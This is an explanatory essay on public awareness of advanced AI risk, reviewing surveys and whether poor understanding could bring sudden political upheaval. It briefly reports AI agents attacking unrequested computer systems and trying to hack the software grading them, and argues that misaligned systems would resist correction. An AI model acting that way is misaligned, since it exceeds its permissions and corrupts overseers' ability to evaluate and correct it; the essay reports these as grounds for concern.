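# Public awareness of advanced AI risk, and whether low understanding makes sudden upheaval more likely

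## The claim and what its terms mean

One argument holds that because most people know little about how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may soon become, they will react suddenly and disruptively when they find out. The argument is about advanced AI, which here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, as well as the systems now approaching that level. Pollsters have asked the public about AI for several years, so there is a fair amount of evidence on what people know and fear. It is harder to establish whether a poorly informed public is also volatile, and that question belongs as much to sociology and political science as to the study of AI.

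In some versions of the argument, the public might find out that AI will take over a large share of paid work. In others, the public might find out about extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans.

Researchers who take extinction risk seriously usually begin with how developers make AI systems. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its goals, so nobody can be certain what it will pursue in situations the training did not cover. A system with unintended aims and more skill than its overseers would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving those aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, added two recent grounds for worry. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun people's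 ability to understand and control the results. A swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) belonging to the rival company OpenAI had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the software that graded their work.

Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far less severe than killing everyone, and researchers disagree about how likely AI is to go that far. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, names leading figures in the field whose outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected the idea that the odds are fixed. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a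 model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, public pressure on developers could raise or lower the risk.

### Who makes the claim

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a policy version of the claim in *The Coming AI Backlash*, written after March 2026. AI was not then on the polling company Gallup's list of the issues American voters consider most important, but McGuire expects it to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election because he thinks disruption is coming "far sooner than most people think". He argues that the longer legislators put off serious policy, the more pressure builds and the more likely they are to end up with "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis". His timing rests on estimates that the capabilities of the best models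 double about every four months. At that rate, they would double eight times in the 32 months before the election, a 256-fold increase, which is close to his figure of 250. The calculation does not show how much a 250-fold gain on such a measure would disrupt people's lives.

An earlier version, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in late 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what "advanced AI" means here.) Its author argues that people have so far formed opinions only about chatbots, which lack lasting goals and do little in the world. Few people really imagine a machine with intelligence and purposes of its own, and those who do tend to find it alarming. The author therefore suggests, without predicting it, that visible proof of such a machine could change attitudes within weeks. The comparison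 is to COVID-19, when a few people became very worried, forcefully told others to worry too, and the alarm spread.

Technology leaders have tended to assert only parts of the argument. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) reported that Amodei told a podcast in February 2026 that an AI "tsunami" was approaching and society was not ready for it. Landymore, in *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon*, quotes his complaint that there is no "wider recognition in society of what's about to happen". This describes ignorance but does not include a prediction of revolt. In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that the world needs time to prepare for "social, political, and economic upheaval", according to Fortune (2026), but the causes he listed, such as jobs that disappear forever, would cause trouble whether or not people saw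 them coming. The News International's *Billionaire Mark Cuban says your feed may be bigger AI threat* (2026) reported the investor's view that people's reactions to what they see on social media are a greater risk than the technology.

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a similar-looking academic theory in which the upheaval comes from anticipation, whereas the LessWrong version of the claim attributes it to surprise. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in the life of a society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI to arrive. This requires a public that is already paying attention.

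### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it goes like this:

1. Most people underrate what advanced AI may soon do.
2. Events will correct them.
3. The less people knew beforehand, the larger and faster the correction.
4. Many people then act at about the same time.
5. Institutions cannot absorb so much pressure at once, and the result is upheaval instead of ordinary policy change.

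Upheaval here means an abrupt, widespread political reaction that ordinary institutions struggle to absorb.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is the expectations gap, the difference between what the public and AI developers expect AI to be able to do by a given date. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The gap shows that somebody is wrong, but not who. Some of the public's ignorance also comes from lack of access rather than inattention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column pointed out in September 2026 that the laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. People would eventually learn the same facts in either case, but they would also have someone to blame if companies had hidden those facts from them.

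Premise 2 requires events that are visible enough to change minds and that happen while public opinion can still affect the outcome. In the LessWrong post, the best hope is an AI that is recognisably human-like in its persistence and independence but still too weak to be dangerous. Large job losses are the other candidate.

Premise 3 distinguishes this argument from the simpler claim that disruptive technology causes upheaval, and hardly anyone defends it directly. Two countries could end up with the same beliefs about AI, one through ten small steps over ten years and the other through a single step, ten times as large, in one month. If political reaction is proportional to the change in belief, both countries get the same total reaction and only the timing differs. Ignorance makes things worse only if the one large step causes more trouble than the ten small ones combined. That may well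 happen if parties and legislatures can handle only one surprise at a time, but then premise 3 depends on premise 5. Some people may also not change their beliefs at all, since a person who ignored AI before the news broke can go on ignoring it afterwards.

Sacher and colleagues offer a little indirect support. Among both US workers and Anthropic staff, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. So if the public came to expect as much from AI as the staff do, its fears about jobs might rise to the staff's level too. But the survey compared different people rather than following the same people as their expectations changed.

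McGuire could be right even if premise 3 is false. In his account, the pressure comes from people losing their livelihoods and from delay in Washington, and both would hurt a well-informed public too.

Premise 4 moves from a change in many separate minds to a single event. Opinions can change quickly without anyone acting on them, and people who do act can do so at different times over many years. Premise 5 is demanding because institutions absorb a good deal without strain. According to McGuire, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, all within ordinary politics. Gates evidently doubts that existing arrangements will be enough. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported that he wants new national institutions to coordinate AI policy across areas from employment to health, along with an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections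 and aviation regulation.

### Awareness, understanding, concern and salience

Writers on public opinion about AI often conflate awareness, understanding, concern and salience. Awareness is having the idea that AI might be dangerous. The strict test is unprompted awareness, which means naming AI as a danger in answer to an open question that does not mention it. Understanding is how well a person's beliefs about what AI can do, and may soon do, match the best available evidence. Concern is saying one is worried about AI when a survey asks directly. Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about when voting or acting.

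A person can have any one of these without the others. Imagine a voter called Ruth who, when asked what might one day wipe out humanity, says "AI, or an asteroid" because she has seen the films. She is aware of the risk, but she doesn't worry about either, has no idea what current AI systems can do, and votes on hospital waiting times.

She could instead have understanding. Every month she gives an AI agent a reconciliation that used to take her two days. She knows roughly where the agent makes mistakes and expects next year's version to make fewer. She is close to retirement, and it has never occurred to her that AI could be dangerous or have anything to do with elections.

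Concern on its own is probably the most familiar case. Ruth tells a pollster she is very worried about AI, but only because the pollster asked. She thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and by the evening she has forgotten the call. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described something close to this in a podcast interview with Wiblin about Pew's surveys. She said people are willing to use AI for daily chores but persistently worry about what it will do to society.

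AI can be salient to voters who neither worry about it nor understand it, because people also vote for things they like. Suppose a data centre pays for the new school in Ruth's town. She will back whichever candidate promises to keep the data centre open, so her vote depends on AI, although she isn't worried about it and couldn't say what the data centre does.

The argument is that if the public poorly understands the risks of advanced AI, the issue is more likely to suddenly become prominent in people's minds. Surveys of concern measure neither understanding nor prominence, so either side can cite a finding of widespread concern.

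### What would count as sudden upheaval

"Sudden" means within weeks or months. The best-known change in American opinion so far was slower than that. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Reactions also differ in severity, and observers could check for a sign of each degree.

| Outcome | Observable sign | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
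| Opinion shift | Answers to an identical survey question move ten points or more within a few months and stay there | A drift over years, or a jump that fades with the news |
| Electoral shock | Seats change hands over AI, and voters name it among their main reasons | Candidates bring up AI in speeches |
| Emergency legislation or moratorium | A government halts some AI work by a binding act, within weeks and outside its usual procedure | Drastic bills that nobody has passed |
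| Mass protest or strike | Tens of thousands march over AI, or workers in several industries stop work | A hunger strike by a few activists |
| Violence | Groups in different places repeatedly attack people, laboratories or data centres | A lone attacker |

The numbers are rough conventions, and others would work if they were fixed before the event. A shift in opinion alone is not upheaval, though it may precede upheaval. The other four can be upheaval if they strain the institutions that must deal with them. McGuire mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on building data centres, but this is still a proposal. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI, stayed within one industry.

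A society need not go through these steps in order. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Few of these people could vote, so an electoral shock was not an option for them. Wilkins, writing for the news site Futurism, discusses the argument that mass unemployment from AI would create the conditions in which political violence has historically begun, because it would leave huge numbers of people with nothing to lose. He grants that it is debatable whether AI will cause unemployment on that scale.

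An abrupt reaction can also be the right one. "Upheaval" describes the speed of a reaction and the strain it puts on institutions, and a public that learned of a grave and imminent danger would have good reason to move fast. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* argues that a public "freakout" could help by pushing the government to take control of the most advanced projects. It could also do harm if it slowed American developers so much that a close race with China led them to cut corners on safety.

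### Three rival views

Suppose two towns have lost the same number of jobs to AI, but only people in the first follow the technology closely and have a good idea of what is coming. The five-premise argument implies that people in the second town will react more strongly to the next shock. Three other predictions are possible.

One is that ignorance produces apathy, so the uninformed town will stay quiet. NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who warned that AI might end humanity, but the news moved on. On this view, movements need triggering events and leaders who can join scattered complaints into one story. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) starts from a 2025 poll in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and asks why they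 keep using it. Their case shows that people can worry about AI without acting, which is perhaps harder to reconcile with premise 4 than apathy caused by ignorance. Jedlička objects to the idea that the public is passive. He criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without serious resistance, because disruptive technology repeatedly provoked organised revolt in the past.

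A second answer is that knowledge produces opposition. Nathan Gardels (2026) states this view in the title *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. If this is right, premise 3 has the direction wrong, and teaching people about AI would cause the backlash it was meant to soften. Much depends on the kind of knowledge. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post on AI and populism, cites a paired survey in which 47% of AI experts but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. Technical knowledge evidently goes together with enthusiasm, although people who choose to work on AI were presumably keen on it already. Being told that AI may kill everyone could easily have the opposite effect.

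The last answer is that grievance and distrust matter more than knowledge, so the two towns will behave much alike. Amodei has conceded that AI suffers from a crisis of trust, saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). Cuban says the big AI firms lost the public because "they all suck at putting people first" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*). *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic politician will turn this resentment into a professional movement whose demand is "ban it". Such a politician would not have to teach voters anything about AI, only ask why its builders are making something they themselves call dangerous. In that case, which town reacts more strongly would depend on which one the politician visits first.

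## How many people connect AI with catastrophe

Far more people say they are concerned about AI's dangers when pollsters ask about them directly than name AI without being prompted. In August 2026, 34% of Americans named AI in answer to an open question about what might cause human extinction, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). A month later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The news about AI grew more alarming between the two surveys, but there was already a large gap in April 2023, when 12% named AI unprompted and 46% of the 20,810 adults who answered YouGov (2023) were concerned that AI would end the human race.

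### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory, which works to make the public aware of such risks, asks American adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if they write "AI" or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, then 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

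Each survey had 300 respondents. If they were a random sample of Americans, the standard error of the latest figure, 34%, would be √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or about 2.7 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 5.4 points, so the true share would probably lie between 29% and 39%. Pooling the two surveys gives an average of 29% and a standard error for the difference of √(0.29 × 0.71 × 2 / 300), or about 3.7 points. The rise from 24% to 34% is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If awareness had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys.

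The Observatory also suggests that awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that, the same rate as in the four months after ChatGPT appeared. But the difference between the two recent rates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so a steady rise could easily produce it.

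All of this arithmetic assumes random sampling, but the Observatory found its respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel (one that anyone may join). A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for how people who sign up for online surveys differ from people who don't, and a bigger sample from the same panel would have the same problem. Panel members may well spend more time around AI than the average American does. A constant bias of that kind would raise every figure in the series and leave the trend roughly intact, but if the panel's membership changed between December and August, that change could account for some of the ten points.

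In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto reported the December result and called the method rough. Some participants did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. Otto put little weight on the 24% itself but considered the upward trend robust.

Such figures can vary widely between surveys, as they did in Britain. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults almost the same question. It also used Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other characteristics. Only 9% named AI. The Observatory's UK figure was 19% at about the time its American figure was 15%, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. The two British surveys asked similar questions, perhaps only months apart, yet the ten-point gap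 between them is as large as the whole American rise between December 2025 and August 2026. The American rise may still be real, since the Observatory used one method throughout, but the American figures could be off by ten points.

On the other hand, the limit of three answers lowers the count for AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Someone who named all three could not also name AI, even if they worried about it. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often, and Rethink Priorities suggested that this may be only because they seldom named climate change, which left them a spare answer. Similarly, some of the American increase since 2022 might come from people who no longer think of pandemics first.

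### Being asked about AI directly

Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, so its sample is better than the Observatory's. But its question is easier to say yes to, because it was whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and almost anything could. In total, 73% of respondents were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Respondents also had to decide whether "concerned" referred to how likely the outcome is or how bad it would be. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten thousand can reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die.

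A poll for Politico in mid-September asked about the size of the risk instead. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, 63% in all. This supports Quinnipiac's finding that a majority takes the possibility seriously, though the 17% figure probably overstates how many Americans are nearly certain that humanity is doomed.

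Many of those who are concerned may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

People can agree with a worry that a pollster describes without having had it beforehand. In 2023 YouGov gave Americans a list of nine things that might wipe out humanity and asked how likely each one was. AI came near the bottom, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely, compared with 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Presumably very few of that 25% had been worrying about aliens before YouGov asked. Saying "somewhat likely" takes a second and commits nobody to anything, and a pollster's question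 implies that the danger is worth taking seriously.

People who don't mention AI may still have thought about it. Rethink Priorities compared its 9% with a 2023 British YouGov survey in which about 17% picked AI from a list of possible causes. The real difference is probably larger, because YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each and nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations, which it called speculative. Some people may never have considered the idea but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Others may have considered it but kept quiet because they thought it would sound silly, and feel freer to choose it from a list. The first group would learn something new from a public warning about AI, while the second would mainly learn that other people share their worry, which could matter just as much for whether they act.

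Concern about AI ending the human race fell between 2023 and 2024, while unprompted awareness rose slightly in roughly the same period. In November 2023, YouGov found 43% concerned, down from 46% in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put the figure at 36% by the end of 2024, although it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Perhaps the warnings of spring 2023 alarmed people who had never heard the idea before, and it then became familiar without becoming more frightening. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. Its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% were concerned, though some of them surely had nuclear weapons in mind.

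### General unease about AI

Most polls about AI ask whether people feel good or bad about the technology and don't mention extinction. Their results depend heavily on which answers people can choose from. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans that used probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population. Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

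Three of the five surveys show the effect of a middle answer. The second row comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | What it asked | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
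| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in the first row but only about 1.6 to one in the last. Pew's middle answer seems to draw people mostly from the positive side, since the negative share hardly changes without it. But the questions also differ, and a person can expect a chatbot to do more good than harm in daily life and still feel uneasy about the spread of AI. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of one sample. Negative answers are more common than positive ones in every survey Roser compares, however the question is asked. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

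Pew's question has the longest record. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Nearly all of that rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release. The share then stayed flat, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI, which it later dropped.

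The Observatory's figure more than doubled during those flat years, from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in August 2026. Perhaps many people who already disliked AI now have another reason to. But people can also associate AI with catastrophe without disliking it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of those who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. Yet in Annenberg's 2026 survey, the heaviest users were the least likely to expect AI to affect the country negatively, at 29%, against 54% of non-users. The surveys are three years apart, but they suggest that some people find AI both useful and dangerous.

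### Party, ideology and age

Until recently, American worry about AI did not follow party lines as worry about climate change does. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that by 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI, and demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in its statistical model.

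In 2026 Democrats became more concerned about AI than Republicans. Pew's June survey found 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned. The split is wider on extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. That same month, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

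President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which may explain why conservatives' views did not change. Even so, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. This matters for the argument about upheaval because the same news can reach everyone and change minds on only one side. Premise 4, that many people act at about the same time, would then apply to only one political camp.

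Pew's average has stayed flat, but concern has changed a lot within some age groups. Among adults under 30, the share mainly concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The oldest group has been near 60% since 2023. Young people had also heard the most about AI in Annenberg's survey, where 57% of those under 30 had heard a lot or a great deal, compared with 28% of those 65 and over. Since Pew finds the youngest and oldest about equally concerned, people evidently don't need to have heard much about AI to worry about it.

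### Britain and other countries

British surveys show that many people worry about AI, but mostly about things other than extinction. Asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016 and about 17% did in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). That autumn the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers ran many warnings about human extinction. Even then, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned human survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

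More recent British figures are similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about the economic effects of AI and that one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. So a fair number of Britons already believe a version of the upheaval argument, though the study traced their fears to lost jobs. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported from the same research that 41% were afraid of AI, and that 24% thought it positive for humanity while 39% disagreed. In YouGov's open-ended interviews in 2026, 32% of British participants mentioned fraud, deepfakes and other misuse. In September YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was still growing.

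Pew Research Center has the best comparisons across countries. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is based on interviews with nationally representative samples, by telephone in countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and face to face in others, including India. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share that only Italy matched. The figure was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

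Those two low numbers probably have different causes. Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the US, so many Indians may not have formed a view. In South Korea, 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, as did 55% in Japan, according to New Space Economy's account of the Pew data. Koreans who gave that middle answer have thought about AI's dangers at least enough to weigh them against something, and the country might look far more worried if the survey hadn't offered it.

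*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a 37-country survey in which awareness of AI was growing, as was concern in some places. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. But Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't mention extinction, so it cannot show how many Koreans or Indians connect AI with catastrophe. The Observatory's test covers far fewer countries. Besides the US and Britain, it covers the Netherlands, where the share naming AI rose from about 11% to 19%.

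### What people still have to find out

If premise 1 means that most people have never connected AI with disaster, it was plausible for the United States in December 2022, when 7% of Americans named AI unprompted. It is much weaker now that about a third do so and a large majority take the danger seriously when someone raises it. The quarter who told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned may well have heard the warnings and rejected them. The premise could still hold in countries like India, where few people had heard much about AI in 2025.

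This also affects premise 3, that there will be a large and sudden correction. According to the Observatory's figures, Americans have already made part of that correction in stages over nearly four years. No upheaval followed the early stages, although the latest and largest is very recent.

The surveys leave more room for surprise about what AI can do and how soon. Ruth, the voter who thought of AI because she had seen the films, would count as aware in the Observatory's survey and might well tell Quinnipiac she was somewhat concerned. She could still be surprised to learn that an AI agent can finish two days of skilled work without help.

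## What people understand about AI, and compared with whom

Pollsters have three ways of measuring what people know about AI. They can ask people to rate their own knowledge, ask them factual questions, or ask what AI will be able to do by some future date and compare the answers with those of experts. The same person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a programmer who works with AI agents all day calls himself an expert and expects agents to do nearly all his work by 2030, but has never heard that AI systems can deceive people. His aunt calls herself a beginner and expects little to change, but she has read about the deception in the newspaper. He would rate his knowledge higher than she would rate hers, but she would do better on a factual question about deception, and nobody can check their forecasts until 2030.

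Real respondents show a similar mismatch. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, respondents rated their own knowledge, answered 16 questions about what AI could already do, and then said whether they thought anyone would develop AI that performs as well as skilled human experts. Among the highest scorers, 8% thought something would prevent it, compared with 26% of the lowest scorers. The figure for people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge was 25%, close to that of the lowest scorers. Some of these self-described experts may have overrated themselves because it was flattering.

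### Anthropic's survey of the public and its staff

The main source on expectations about the future is a study by Sacher and colleagues, who put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, describes the methods. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, from every department, between 9 and 12 August, and left their answers unweighted.

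Respondents saw eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and judged whether AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional. They were asked only what would be technically possible, regardless of whether any company chose to use AI that way. Half of the public answered for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the staff answered for 2030.

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
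|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

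The two rows about people's own work cover only adults with jobs, and the row about time saved covers only those who use AI at work.

The public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed about the next four years. Judged by the staff's answers, then, the public understands current AI fairly well. However, the researchers' percentages exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the public depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

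The figures for people's own work are harder to interpret because the two groups do different jobs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse. AI might chart vital signs and order supplies for her, but it can't bathe patients. If she says AI could do a quarter of her work and a programmer says it could do three-quarters of his, they may still agree about what AI can do. Differences in time saved may also reflect the jobs, since AI may save more time on code than on most other work. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because everyone is predicting the same event.

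Public expectations can also change quickly. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and Park reports that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the economic growth rate implied by the public's answers hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. People now seem to expect greater discoveries from AI, but not much more economic change.

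The researchers derived the 5.4% and 17.1% growth figures by feeding each person's answers into an economic model. No respondent predicted either figure. The model treats a job as a set of tasks, and AI can speed up a task, take it over, leave it unchanged or create a new one. Respondents gave their views on what AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it does without supervision, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers take to find another job. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference in growth. An economy growing at a steady 5.4% a year doubles in about 13 years, while one growing at 17.1% doubles in under four and a half.

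The model leaves out government policy, recessions, highly capable robots and possible catastrophes, so both growth rates are rough. They are still useful for comparing the two groups because the same model produced both. Anthropic describes three scenarios, and the typical American's answers fall close to the middle one, in which AI matters more than the internet did. The typical Anthropic employee's answers imply faster growth than the most extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15% a year.

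### The shared link to unemployment

*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that staff and the public both linked the automation of their own work to higher unemployment, with trend lines of nearly the same slope. The difference in how much AI the two groups expect therefore can't come from opposite theories of the labour market.

DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a machine-written news brief, puts expected unemployment in 2030 at about 8% for the public and over 12% for Anthropic's staff. If those figures are right, bringing the public's expectations into line with the staff's might raise the public's forecast by about four points, past the 10% peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But the public's 8% is already well above the roughly 5% that Anthropic's model derives from the public's other answers. People evidently expect AI to harm employment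 more than their own estimates of what it can do would imply. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate October 2026 survey of over 7,300 adults, in which people thought AI would make the economy grow but would not create jobs.

Most people already expect AI to harm employment, which weakens the idea that the public will panic once it grasps what AI could do to work. People could still be surprised by how much harm it does, or by whose jobs go first.

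### Developers as the yardstick

Anthropic's employees have one advantage as forecasters because they see more of the technology. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, which may help explain why employees worry about unemployment. They also see the limits of AI. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

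Users outside the company also give high estimates. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About half of them said AI could already handle 30% or more of their tasks, so the headline slightly overstates the result. The average American worker expects that share to reach only 28% by 2030. Experience with AI may have raised the users' estimates, or people whose work suits AI may be more likely to become users.

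The same selection problem affects the staff, probably more severely. People who doubt that AI will amount to much have little reason to join an AI company, and the company has little reason to hire them. Anthropic also began with unusual beliefs. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, which is now publicly traded and worth $1 trillion. Many employees presumably own stock, so they would gain if investors came to share their expectations. This doesn't mean they lied to the researchers. People can sincerely believe what suits them, and colleagues who spend all day together tend to pick up each other's forecasts.

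Agreement among 91% of the staff is also weaker evidence than it would be among strangers, because the staff hear the same internal news and work with the same models. An estimate by Peter McCrory, one of the study's authors, is easier to check. According to DoNews, he estimates that Anthropic uses AI about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy. If he is right, ordinary offices should have several agents at work for each employee by early 2028.

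### When experts differ by decades

Independent forecasters disagree with one another, which makes them less useful as a yardstick. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

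*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2047.

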